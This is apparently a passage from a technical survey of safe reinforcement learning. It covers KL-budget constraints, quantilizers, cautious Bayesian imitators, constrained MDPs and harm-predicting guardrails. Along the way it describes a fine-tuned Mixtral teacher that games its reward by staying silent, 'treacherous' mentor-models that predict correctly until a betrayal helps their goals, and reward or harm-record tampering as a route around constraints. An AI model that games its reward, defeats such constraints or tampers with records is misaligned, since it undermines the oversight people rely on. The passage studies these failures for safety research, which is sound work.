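An agent that always commits on its first step, as many standard algorithms do to try out each option, can have infinite expected regret. This happens if the loss grows in proportion to an input's distance from familiar ones, and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. To avoid this, the agent has to check how unfamiliar an input is before experimenting with it.

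Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a ball around the familiar input. For a life of T steps, the ball has a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. The algorithm divides the ball into small cubes and records the rewards from committing in each. In each cube, it commits until the record shows with high confidence that committing there loses reward, and it abstains from then on. It therefore risks mistakes only inside the ball, where each one loses at most about L · ln T. A mistake outside the ball could lose far more.

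If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T. Ignoring constants, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first, T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1), covers what the agent loses while learning inside the ball. The second is T times the probability of an input outside the ball. An agent that never acts loses at most T, and even for n = 1 the first term only falls below T after about 25 million steps.

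The algorithm must be given L and the noise level of the rewards. It also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays and can leave one for later, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway. The model contains no true traps, because the agent can go on earning reward after any single loss. Even a very large loss can therefore be offset if T is large enough.

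Caution also can't help if the agent never sees anything close to what it knows. Liaw and Plaut prove this with a life of T steps in which every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − LT in the other. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that commits even once in the second world loses at least 999, and an agent that never commits in the first world gives up 1,000. The agent can't tell the worlds apart without committing, so if they are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500 whatever it does. This bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

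## Keeping the agent close to trusted behaviour

Designers can also require an agent pursuing reward to behave similarly to a policy they already trust. They choose a base policy ρ and a budget b, and the agent looks for the highest-value policy π whose KL divergence from ρ is at most b. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that developers had fine-tuned the leading language models of the time in much this way. The base policy was a model trained to predict human text, which developers then trained for reward while penalising departures from its original predictions.

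### What a KL budget buys

The KL divergence of π from ρ over the agent's life is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = the sum over all action sequences a of π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

taken for whichever observations make it largest. Imagine somebody who watches the actions and tries to work out whether π or ρ is choosing them. If it is π, the divergence is the amount of evidence for π that this person should expect to collect. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

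If ρ never takes some action, giving that action any probability makes the agent's divergence from ρ infinite, so an agent with a finite limit on divergence never takes it either. Other measures of distance lack this property. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent with a limit of 0.01 on this distance can move a probability of 0.01 from its ordinary actions to an action that ρ never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under ρ are those that maximise expected reward, which are the actions the designers were worried about if the reward is flawed.

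A KL budget is much less strict about actions that are merely rare. To raise the probability of some course of action from q to p, the agent has to spend at least

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For a course of action that the base policy takes once in a million lives, this gives:

| Budget in nats | Highest probability the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
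| 13.8 | 100% |

So even if the base policy is the mentor's own, a budget of 10 nats gives little protection against a disaster that the mentor would cause once in a million lives.

### Sampling from the best trusted plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), limits the probability of each plan separately. The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer given this task would take the plans a trusted trader might choose, rank them by expected reward, and keep the best ones until they account for a fraction q of the trader's total probability. It would then pick one of these at random, in proportion to the trader's own probabilities.

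Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others get probability 0. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the trusted policy.

This holds for every such cost at once, including costs nobody has thought of. If the trader's plans cause a crash one time in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000, even if it ranks all the crash-causing plans at the top. An agent that asks the trader for 100 plans and takes the best has the same guarantee.

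The quantilizer's KL divergence from the trader is at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats here. But an agent constrained only to keep its KL divergence within 4.6 nats could raise the chance of a crash to 38 per cent. KL divergence is an average over everything the agent might do, so the agent can use all the divergence it is allowed to make one outcome more likely.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each action separately. With q = 0.01, a sequence of ten actions could become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. Quantilizing over whole plans or policies is safer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the reward omits an unknown penalty, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

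According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing is the best choice if some actions are both fairly common in the trusted behaviour and much better than average. Otherwise, plain imitation tends to be better. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does, so its imitation of a person filling in the grid hardly ever produces a solution. If the imitation succeeds once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in ten million. To solve puzzles reliably, it needs a q of about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a billion times the trusted policy's cost.

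### A prediction in place of the mentor

All this assumes that the designers have the trusted policy itself. Usually they have only a model trained to predict it, and an agent that stays close to the model's predictions may still be far from the mentor's actual behaviour.

Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button, while the model gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The mentor's KL divergence from the model is only 0.0001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of 0 from the model, but its divergence from the mentor is infinite because it sometimes presses the button and the mentor never does.

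Training doesn't remove the problem, because the divergence it reduces is that of the mentor from the model. It heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something the mentor does, but barely penalises it for giving a low probability, rather than zero, to something the mentor would never do. A reward-seeking agent can then choose whichever of these unlikely actions earn it more reward.

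### How a simple event frees the agent

Cohen and colleagues show how large this gap can be when the prediction is ideal. Their base policy is a Bayesian mixture ξ of all computable mentor-models, weighted by the program prior and conditioned on an arbitrarily long record of the mentor's behaviour. They prove that once an unprecedented event with a short description happens, some policy with nearly the highest possible value has only a small KL divergence from ξ.

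To see why, take any mentor-model ν and an event E that has not happened yet. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions as ν until E happens, then predicts that the mentor will follow π\*, a policy found by searching for one whose value exceeds a target just below the maximum. If this program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights constant until then, however much data the mentor provides.

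Every mentor-model has such a variant, including the true one. When E first happens, the variants therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict π\*. So for any sequence a of later actions,

ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π\*(a).

The ratio π\*(a)/ξ(a) is at most 2^Δ, so its logarithm is at most Δ bits. The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it is also at most Δ bits, or Δ · ln 2 nats.

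If Δ is 20, the agent's total divergence from ξ is at most 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats over the rest of its life, whether that is a hundred steps or a billion. The divergence comes from the switch, because afterwards ξ increasingly predicts what the agent is already doing. The theorem as printed in 2024 divides by ln 2 where it should multiply, which gives 28.9 nats. This is still a valid upper bound, but about twice the one the proof supports.

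The 2020 precedent theorem uses similar false models, but those predict ruin after E, so a pessimistic agent avoids E. The variants here predict that the mentor will start seeking reward, which makes reward-seeking look like something the mentor might do.

Twenty bits is probably optimistic. Δ includes the description of E, the description of the reward (which is short if the agent only adds up rewards), the code for the search, and a number that determines when the search stops. That number depends on how probable the agent's history was. If the probability was around 2 to the power of minus a billion, the exponent alone takes about 30 bits to write down, unless it follows a pattern. So the bound may rise as the history grows, though only logarithmically.

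If Δ is 300 bits, or 208 nats, then over a life of a million actions it comes to only 0.0002 nats per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict can be far too loose. A limit of 5 nats over the agent's whole life might still restrain the agent, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on how many nats the switch takes.

The agent can imitate the base policy until something simple and new happens, so it doesn't have to bring about E itself. Imitation uses none of its budget for diverging from the base policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such event is reaching a round-numbered step. After a billion steps, "step 10¹²" is still in the future, and it takes hardly more bits to describe than "step 10⁶" did. More training data therefore does very little to raise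 the budget that designers can safely allow. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

None of this proves that a policy with nearly maximal reward is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on the earlier argument that the surest way to get maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward.

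### A teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art at the time but has since been far surpassed. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers trained only the teacher. Another model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral without this training served as the base policy.

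Developers usually apply a fixed KL penalty to each token. When the researchers tried this, either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. They instead designed a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

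When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the scoring model treated as neutral and scored 0.5. Empty replies are short, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Much of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. Ten nats were too few for the complete switch, but the teacher used nearly all of them moving in that direction.

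Following a course of action that the base policy takes once in 22,000 conversations moves an agent 10 nats from that policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They therefore guess that the agent, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, was more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral had learned to imitate.

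They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It preferred the less heavily optimised teacher in every comparison:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

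The researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens, so that the same budget allowed less divergence per token, and retrained the agents. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The researchers advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to move a predictive model into simple behaviour that people would seldom show. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence probably maximises this reward, but it would be simple whatever the reward was. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and nothing in the conversations served as an unprecedented event. In the July 2025 conference version, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter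 and colleagues (2025) still described systems as too weak to show the theoretical failure precisely.

In a LessWrong thread about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where tiny changes to a picture cause a classifier to mislabel it. The commenter suggested checking behaviour at several scales, for example by penalising odd summaries of the conversation as well as odd tokens. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary. But the summaries would need their own base model, and it isn't obvious that it would give odd ones a low enough probability.

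### Using the lowest plausible probability

An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to any action it cannot rule out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed an imitator that underestimates the probability of each action instead. It receives no reward and tries to act as the mentor would in a world that never restarts, asking the mentor when it is unsure.

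The imitator ranks its mentor-models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

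Here is an example from the chemical plant:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Weight divided by total so far | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the mentor carries on | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Chance that the mentor opens valve 7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Chance that the mentor shuts down | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

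With α = 0.05, the top set contains the first three models. The imitator carries on with probability 0.70, asks with probability 0.25, shuts down with probability 0.05, and never opens the valve by itself. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would open the valve with probability of about 0.06.

The method depends on the mentor's true policy πᵐ staying in the top set. Any model with a weight of at least α is in the set, because the total it is compared with cannot exceed 1. By the martingale argument described earlier, the true policy's weight stays above α throughout the imitator's life with probability at least 1 − α/w(πᵐ). If the true policy starts with a weight of 0.5, setting α = 0.005 makes this probability at least 99 per cent.

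Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator, πᵅ, as the base policy for an agent that seeks reward. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set is no higher than the mentor's own, so πᵅ(a) ≤ πᵐ(a) for every action. Multiplying over the steps gives the same inequality for every sequence of actions. For any policy π it follows that

ln( π(a)/πᵅ(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a)/πᵐ(a) ),

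and averaging over the sequences that π produces gives

KL(π ‖ πᵅ) ≥ KL(π ‖ πᵐ).

So any policy within a given budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the mentor, and the agent will never do something the mentor would never do. The variants that defeated the ordinary constraint can't weaken this one, because although some of them may still be in the top set, adding a model to the set can only lower the minimum.

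The constraint may now be too strict. In the example, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.75, so a policy that always acts for itself must diverge from the imitator by at least −ln 0.75, or about 0.29 nats, on that step. If the models disagree so much that every action gets a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite whatever the agent does. The agent must therefore be free to decline to act, and preferably to ask a person. Designers can discourage it from declining too often by giving a value of 0 to any life in which it stops acting.

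The remedy also gives no more protection than the mentor's policy does. If the mentor would cause a disaster once in a billion lives, an agent with a budget of 20 nats can still raise that probability to about 97 per cent. The guarantee is strong only for things the mentor never does.

Keeping the agent close to trusted behaviour may also limit what it can achieve. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The answer was that reward can be extrapolated further, because people could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were nothing like what they would have done. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and expect their method to allow decently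 superhuman but not optimal performance.

They couldn't test the remedy because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator on a real computer. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

### How often the imitator asks

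An imitator that always asked would match its mentor perfectly, so the result needs a limit on queries. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t and |A| the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

the expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w(πᵐ) + 12).

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking tends to 0, but the queries may never stop, as with the pessimistic agent. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 in the first million steps and keep growing.

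For two actions, w(πᵐ) = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the right-hand side is about 10⁹, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first billion steps. Over a trillion steps, it means the imitator asks on at most about 10 per cent of them. The designers have to reduce α in proportion to w(πᵐ), so the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w(πᵐ). If the true policy starts with a tenth of the weight, the bound is about 8,000 times as large. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and suggest the same remedy as for the pessimistic agent, an initial period in which only the mentor acts.

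The imitator asks far less often in their small experiment, where the mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) possible mentor-models. A client quits if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other pattern of preferences than under the client's own.

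With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the mentor handled roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is evidently very loose, at least for simple mentors like this one.

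Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of bad events. If the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on who chose it, an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the mentor is also unlikely under the imitator (leaving aside the small chance that the true policy drops out of the top set). The bound covers whole sequences of actions, so it addresses the worry that small errors could add up to something the mentor would never have done.

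But "sufficiently unlikely" is an extreme condition. With the numbers used above and a life of only 1,000 steps, the bound gives no useful limit unless the event has a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰ under the mentor. In practice, the theorem as proved covers little beyond events that the mentor would never cause.

### Mentors who make rare mistakes

Real mentors occasionally make mistakes, but the 2019 theorem for delegative reinforcement learning assumes that the mentor takes unsafe actions with probability exactly 0. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of the imitator, Kosoy remarked that delegative reinforcement learning already used the imitator's method of asking for help when plausible models disagree. Cohen asked whether that agent had any protection against a trap that its mentor falls into with probability 10⁻⁹, and Kosoy agreed that, because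 of the theorem's assumption, it had none.

Kosoy thought the theorem would extend easily to a mentor who makes mistakes, as long as mistakes are much rarer than the mentor's best actions. The designers would have to know both rates to get the best bound on regret. Cohen objected that there may be infinitely many kinds of trap, each with its own probability, and designers won't know them. His imitator needs only an estimate of the true policy's prior weight. Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims, since an agent that is supposed to outperform its mentor needs stronger assumptions than one that only has to imitate.

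Cohen wanted to limit the ratio of the agent's chance of doing something unsafe to its mentor's. Kosoy hadn't worked out such a ratio, and the imitator's theorem is far from giving a useful one. When another participant asked for a bound only slightly above the mentor's chance of catastrophe, Cohen thought this was achievable but said he hadn't proved it.

### Models that are wrong at the worst moment

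The same participant gave an example of why the imitator might have to ask a great many questions. Suppose there are N equally likely mentor-models, only one of them true, and N decisions to make. At one unknown decision, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a different false model is wrong and the rest are correct. One model therefore disagrees with the other N − 1 at every decision, and the imitator can't tell whether that model is the true one. It has to ask at all N decisions, so the number of questions is the inverse of the true policy's prior weight. Under the program prior, that number could be astronomically large.

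Cohen agreed with the example but thought it was an unrealistic starting point. Most false models would fail to predict even one paragraph of the mentor's writing. If each observation eliminates half the competing weight, a true policy with an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can reach a substantial weight after about 1,000 observations.

The disagreement was about which models would remain after that. A mentor-model could contain a planner with its own goals, which predicts the mentor correctly until the moment when a false prediction would most advance those goals. Ordinary data cannot eliminate such models. Cohen estimated that the number of questions would then be at most proportional to the combined weight of these models divided by the weight of the true policy, and didn't think this ratio would be very large. The other participant replied that if the models are a trillion bits long, the true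 one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, making the ratio around 2¹⁰⁰.

Cohen expected the true model to be the shorter one. A treacherous model has to predict what the mentor would do and also determine when to depart from it, so it seems to contain a true model as a part. But a part can take more bits to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The participant added that if Cohen was right, designers could use the shortest model that fits and wouldn't need the cautious imitator. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

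Kosoy sketched a way for the agent to ask fewer questions when the mentor and all the models are deterministic and there are two actions. Suppose the designers know that the true model has prior weight of at least δ and that the treacherous models have combined weight of at most ε. The agent acts without asking only if all the remaining models agree, or if the models that favour one action outweigh the others by more than ε. Treacherous models alone cannot create such a lead. At first each question eliminates about half the remaining weight, and later each one eliminates at least one model, so the total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is a little over 100 questions, compared with up to 10,000 in the earlier example. The sketch doesn't help if ε/δ really is 2¹⁰⁰.

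Another commenter showed what happens if α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ mentor-models with equal weight, and all the false ones predict good behaviour until the mentor is distracted, when they all predict an action that kills the mentor. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, and the true one has about a one in a million chance of being among them. The imitator would very probably kill the mentor. Its later questions would then go unanswered, so the surviving models would be those that predict a mentor who does nothing. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set includes every model. The true model's prediction then differs from the others, so the imitator asks the mentor before acting. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee doesn't apply when α is larger than the true policy's prior weight.

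Replacing the exact posterior with a group of neural networks would create a similar danger, because networks trained in the same way on the same data can make the same mistakes. If none of them resembles the mentor at the critical moment, they may all choose the same wrong action, and the agent will not ask the mentor. Cohen accepted this in the discussion and claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

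## Explicit safety constraints and bounds on the probability of harm

If designers can say which outcomes count as harmful, they can limit harm directly instead of relying on unfamiliarity or trusted behaviour as a guide. The standard way to do this is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each step. It looks for the policy that maximises

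E( r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … )   subject to   E( c₁ + γ c₂ + γ² c₃ + … ) ≤ κ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and κ is a limit that the designers choose. The controller of a chemical reactor, for example, might incur a cost of 1 for every minute above a safe temperature.

According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), this formula is popular because costs add up over time just as rewards do. An algorithm can therefore give the cost c a weight λ, treat r − λc as an ordinary reward, and increase λ until the expected cost falls within the limit.

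### What the agent has to know first

An agent that has to discover the costs by trial and error will probably exceed the limit while it learns. To prevent this, researchers usually give the agent either the exact constraint or a safe policy with periodic resets, the two kinds of prior knowledge that Plaut and colleagues list.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts with a known safe policy, whose expected cost must be strictly below the limit. It follows this policy until a cautious estimate of the policy's cost is less than halfway from its known cost to the limit. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose cautiously estimated cost is within the limit. With high probability the agent never exceeds the limit on expected cost, and its regret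 over K episodes grows roughly as √K.

If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, Liu and colleagues' method still keeps the total excess cost below a fixed bound, however many episodes there are. The bound can be very large. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a safe policy whose cost is 1 unit below the limit, the bound's main term is about 2 × 10⁸ units of cost, ignoring constants and logarithms.

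A known safe policy also lets the agent try out policies that may be unsafe. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 8, and a new policy might cost as much as 18. If the agent runs the safe policy with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.2, the expected cost is at most 10. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use this kind of mixing to search for a policy with a wider safety margin, which then leaves more room for experiments. If d is the margin of the known policy and ρ is the widest margin any policy has, their agent's regret over T episodes grows as

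√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

leaving out logarithms and other factors, and they prove that no safe algorithm can do substantially better. For a million episodes with ρ = 1 and d = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 100, so starting with a thin margin costs relatively little in the long run.

This guarantee covers every episode, but only in expectation. In a fifth of the episodes in the example, the agent runs a policy that may incur a cost of 18.

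### Safe on average

Limiting the expected cost does not prohibit individual violations, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains. In a small example based on one in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), an agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. The designers allow three units of damage. An agent that goes left with probability 0.75 at every step does three units on average, so it satisfies a limit on expected damage, but it does four or more units in 32 per cent of episodes.

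To be certain of staying within the limit, the agent has to remember how much damage it has already done, and go left three times and then right. Castellano and colleagues prove that such an agent needs no memory beyond its remaining allowance. But to calculate how much allowance each action requires, it must know which transitions are possible, and an agent that considers all computable environments can hardly rule out any transitions.

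A policy that meets a limit on expected cost can still exceed the budget by an arbitrarily large amount in some lifetimes of the agent. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the best policy under such a limit sometimes goes far over budget. With a budget of 10, a policy that costs 5,000 in one of every thousand lifetimes and nothing in the rest meets the limit, because its expected cost is 5.

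Some algorithms also average over episodes. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that when safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones, the total violation is 0 if half of the policies an agent tries are under the limit and half are over it by the same amount. Liu and colleagues' bound on excess cost allows this cancellation.

Discounting weakens the limit further, just as it reduces the weight an agent gives to distant losses of reward. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe with a cost of 1 that is certain to happen after 500 steps stays within a limit of 0.01.

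Designers can instead limit the probability of any unsafe step occurring during the run. Wachi and colleagues point out that this probability never exceeds the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number also limits the probability. But this limit may be far too strict. A robot with a 0.5 per cent chance of getting stuck in an unsafe area for 1,000 steps takes five unsafe steps on average. A limit of 0.01 on that average would rule out its policy even if the designers would accept a 1 per cent chance of harm.

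Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work directly with the probability of harm. They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, then ran them on the real machines without further training. Their theorem guarantees that violations during training stay small with high probability, provided the chance of harm is estimated accurately after every change to the policy. Estimating it to within 0.01 at each of 1,000 updates, with a 1 per cent chance of ever being wrong, requires at least 260,000 trial runs per update. This is possible for a simulated robot but not for an agent with a single life. The theorem also makes assumptions that the practical version of their method does not meet.

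### A predictor that can refuse

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a safeguard for agents that cannot start over. A separate predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a program called a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C. The guardrail checks only the agent's actions, so the agent can pursue any goal.

The predictor has a posterior over world-models, and each model gives its own probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who correctly expects harm, but the highest estimate is never below the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the predictor needs a rule for which ones to consider.

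Suppose an agent proposes to open a valve, and the predictor has four models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight times probability | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the bottom row, about 0.035. A guardrail that uses the average with C = 0.05 would let the agent open the valve. The cautious guardrail uses the same kind of top set as the imitator in the previous section. With α = 0.05, the set holds the first three models, so the cautious bound is 0.2 and the guardrail blocks the action.

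### Independent and dependent data

The simplest case is when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The true model's weight then tends to 1, so it eventually becomes and remains the heaviest model. From then on, the predictor can pick the model with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. That model's product is at least as large as the true model's, and its weight is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. In the table, the predictor would pick Model 4 and report a probability of harm of 0.9.

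The theorem doesn't establish when the true model will have the most weight. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to a false model's weight by the KL divergence between the two models. If that divergence is 0.1 nats and the false model starts with a million times the weight, the true model needs about 140 observations to match it. A smaller divergence means it needs more.

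An agent's observations are not independent draws, because its earlier actions affect what it sees. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rely on the floor of δ · w(μ) under the weight of the true environment μ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all ν, of w(ν | h) · p(harm in ν) / (δ · w(μ)).

This holds because, when ν is the true model, its weight divided by δ · w(μ) is at least 1, so the right-hand side is at least the true model's probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. If w(μ) = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound in the example is 0.018/0.05 = 0.36. If w(μ) = 0.01, it is 18, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

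The main bound uses the top set. If α is less than δ · w(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the top set at every step, and therefore

true probability of harm ≤ the largest p(harm in ν) for any ν in the top set.

This bound cannot exceed 1. With w(μ) = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it holds with probability at least 0.9, and its value in the example is 0.2. With w(μ) = 0.01, the designers need an α below 0.001 for it to hold with the same probability. The top set then includes Model 4, and the value of the bound rises to 0.9.

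The main bound holds for every step and every possible action at once. As long as the true model is in the top set, an exact predictor will not underestimate the danger of any action, even if the agent searches through millions of them. But the threshold C applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent whose actions each have a 10 per cent chance of causing harm has about a 93 per cent chance of causing it within 25 steps.

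### Ten slot machines that can explode

They tested the guardrails on a simulated row of ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features that are either present or absent, and the agent can see them. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Any reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the episode. The researchers set this level at the average reward one would expect from the best of the ten machines, so the machines with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. This represents cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

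There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, which start with equal weight. The agent plays for up to 25 steps and chooses machines at random, favouring those it expects to give high rewards. If the guardrail blocks all ten machines, the episode ends. The experiment used 10,000 episodes to compare guardrails based on the top set, on the rule for independent data and on the average over models, along with a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true probability of harm.

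With the cheating guardrail, there were almost no explosions when C was low, but many when C was 0.1. With the guardrail based on the average, there were none when C was low but many when it was higher, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail. The results for the guardrail based on the top set depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and the agent often died. For values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the guardrail based on the average. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as conservative as the top set with a low α.

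The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the top set to a plain average. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem provides a guarantee only if α is below about 0.001. Values that small are towards the end of the range where the guardrail stops nearly everything.

In a second test, the agent chose machines uniformly at random, with no refusals and no explosions. For larger values of α, the bound was at or above the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

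### The price of a cautious bound

The designers need a process that produces data about harm, but they don't have to write a complete rule for what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the predictor could learn to interpret an ordinary-language description of harm and treat different readings of it as different hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, by contrast, covers harms that nobody has defined.

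Data about harm raise the same problem as data about reward. While the records are accurate, a model that predicts actual harm and a model that predicts recorded harm fit them equally well. If somebody falsifies a record, the evidence favours the model that predicts recorded harm. With a small enough α, both models are very likely to stay in the top set until the first falsification. If the model that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

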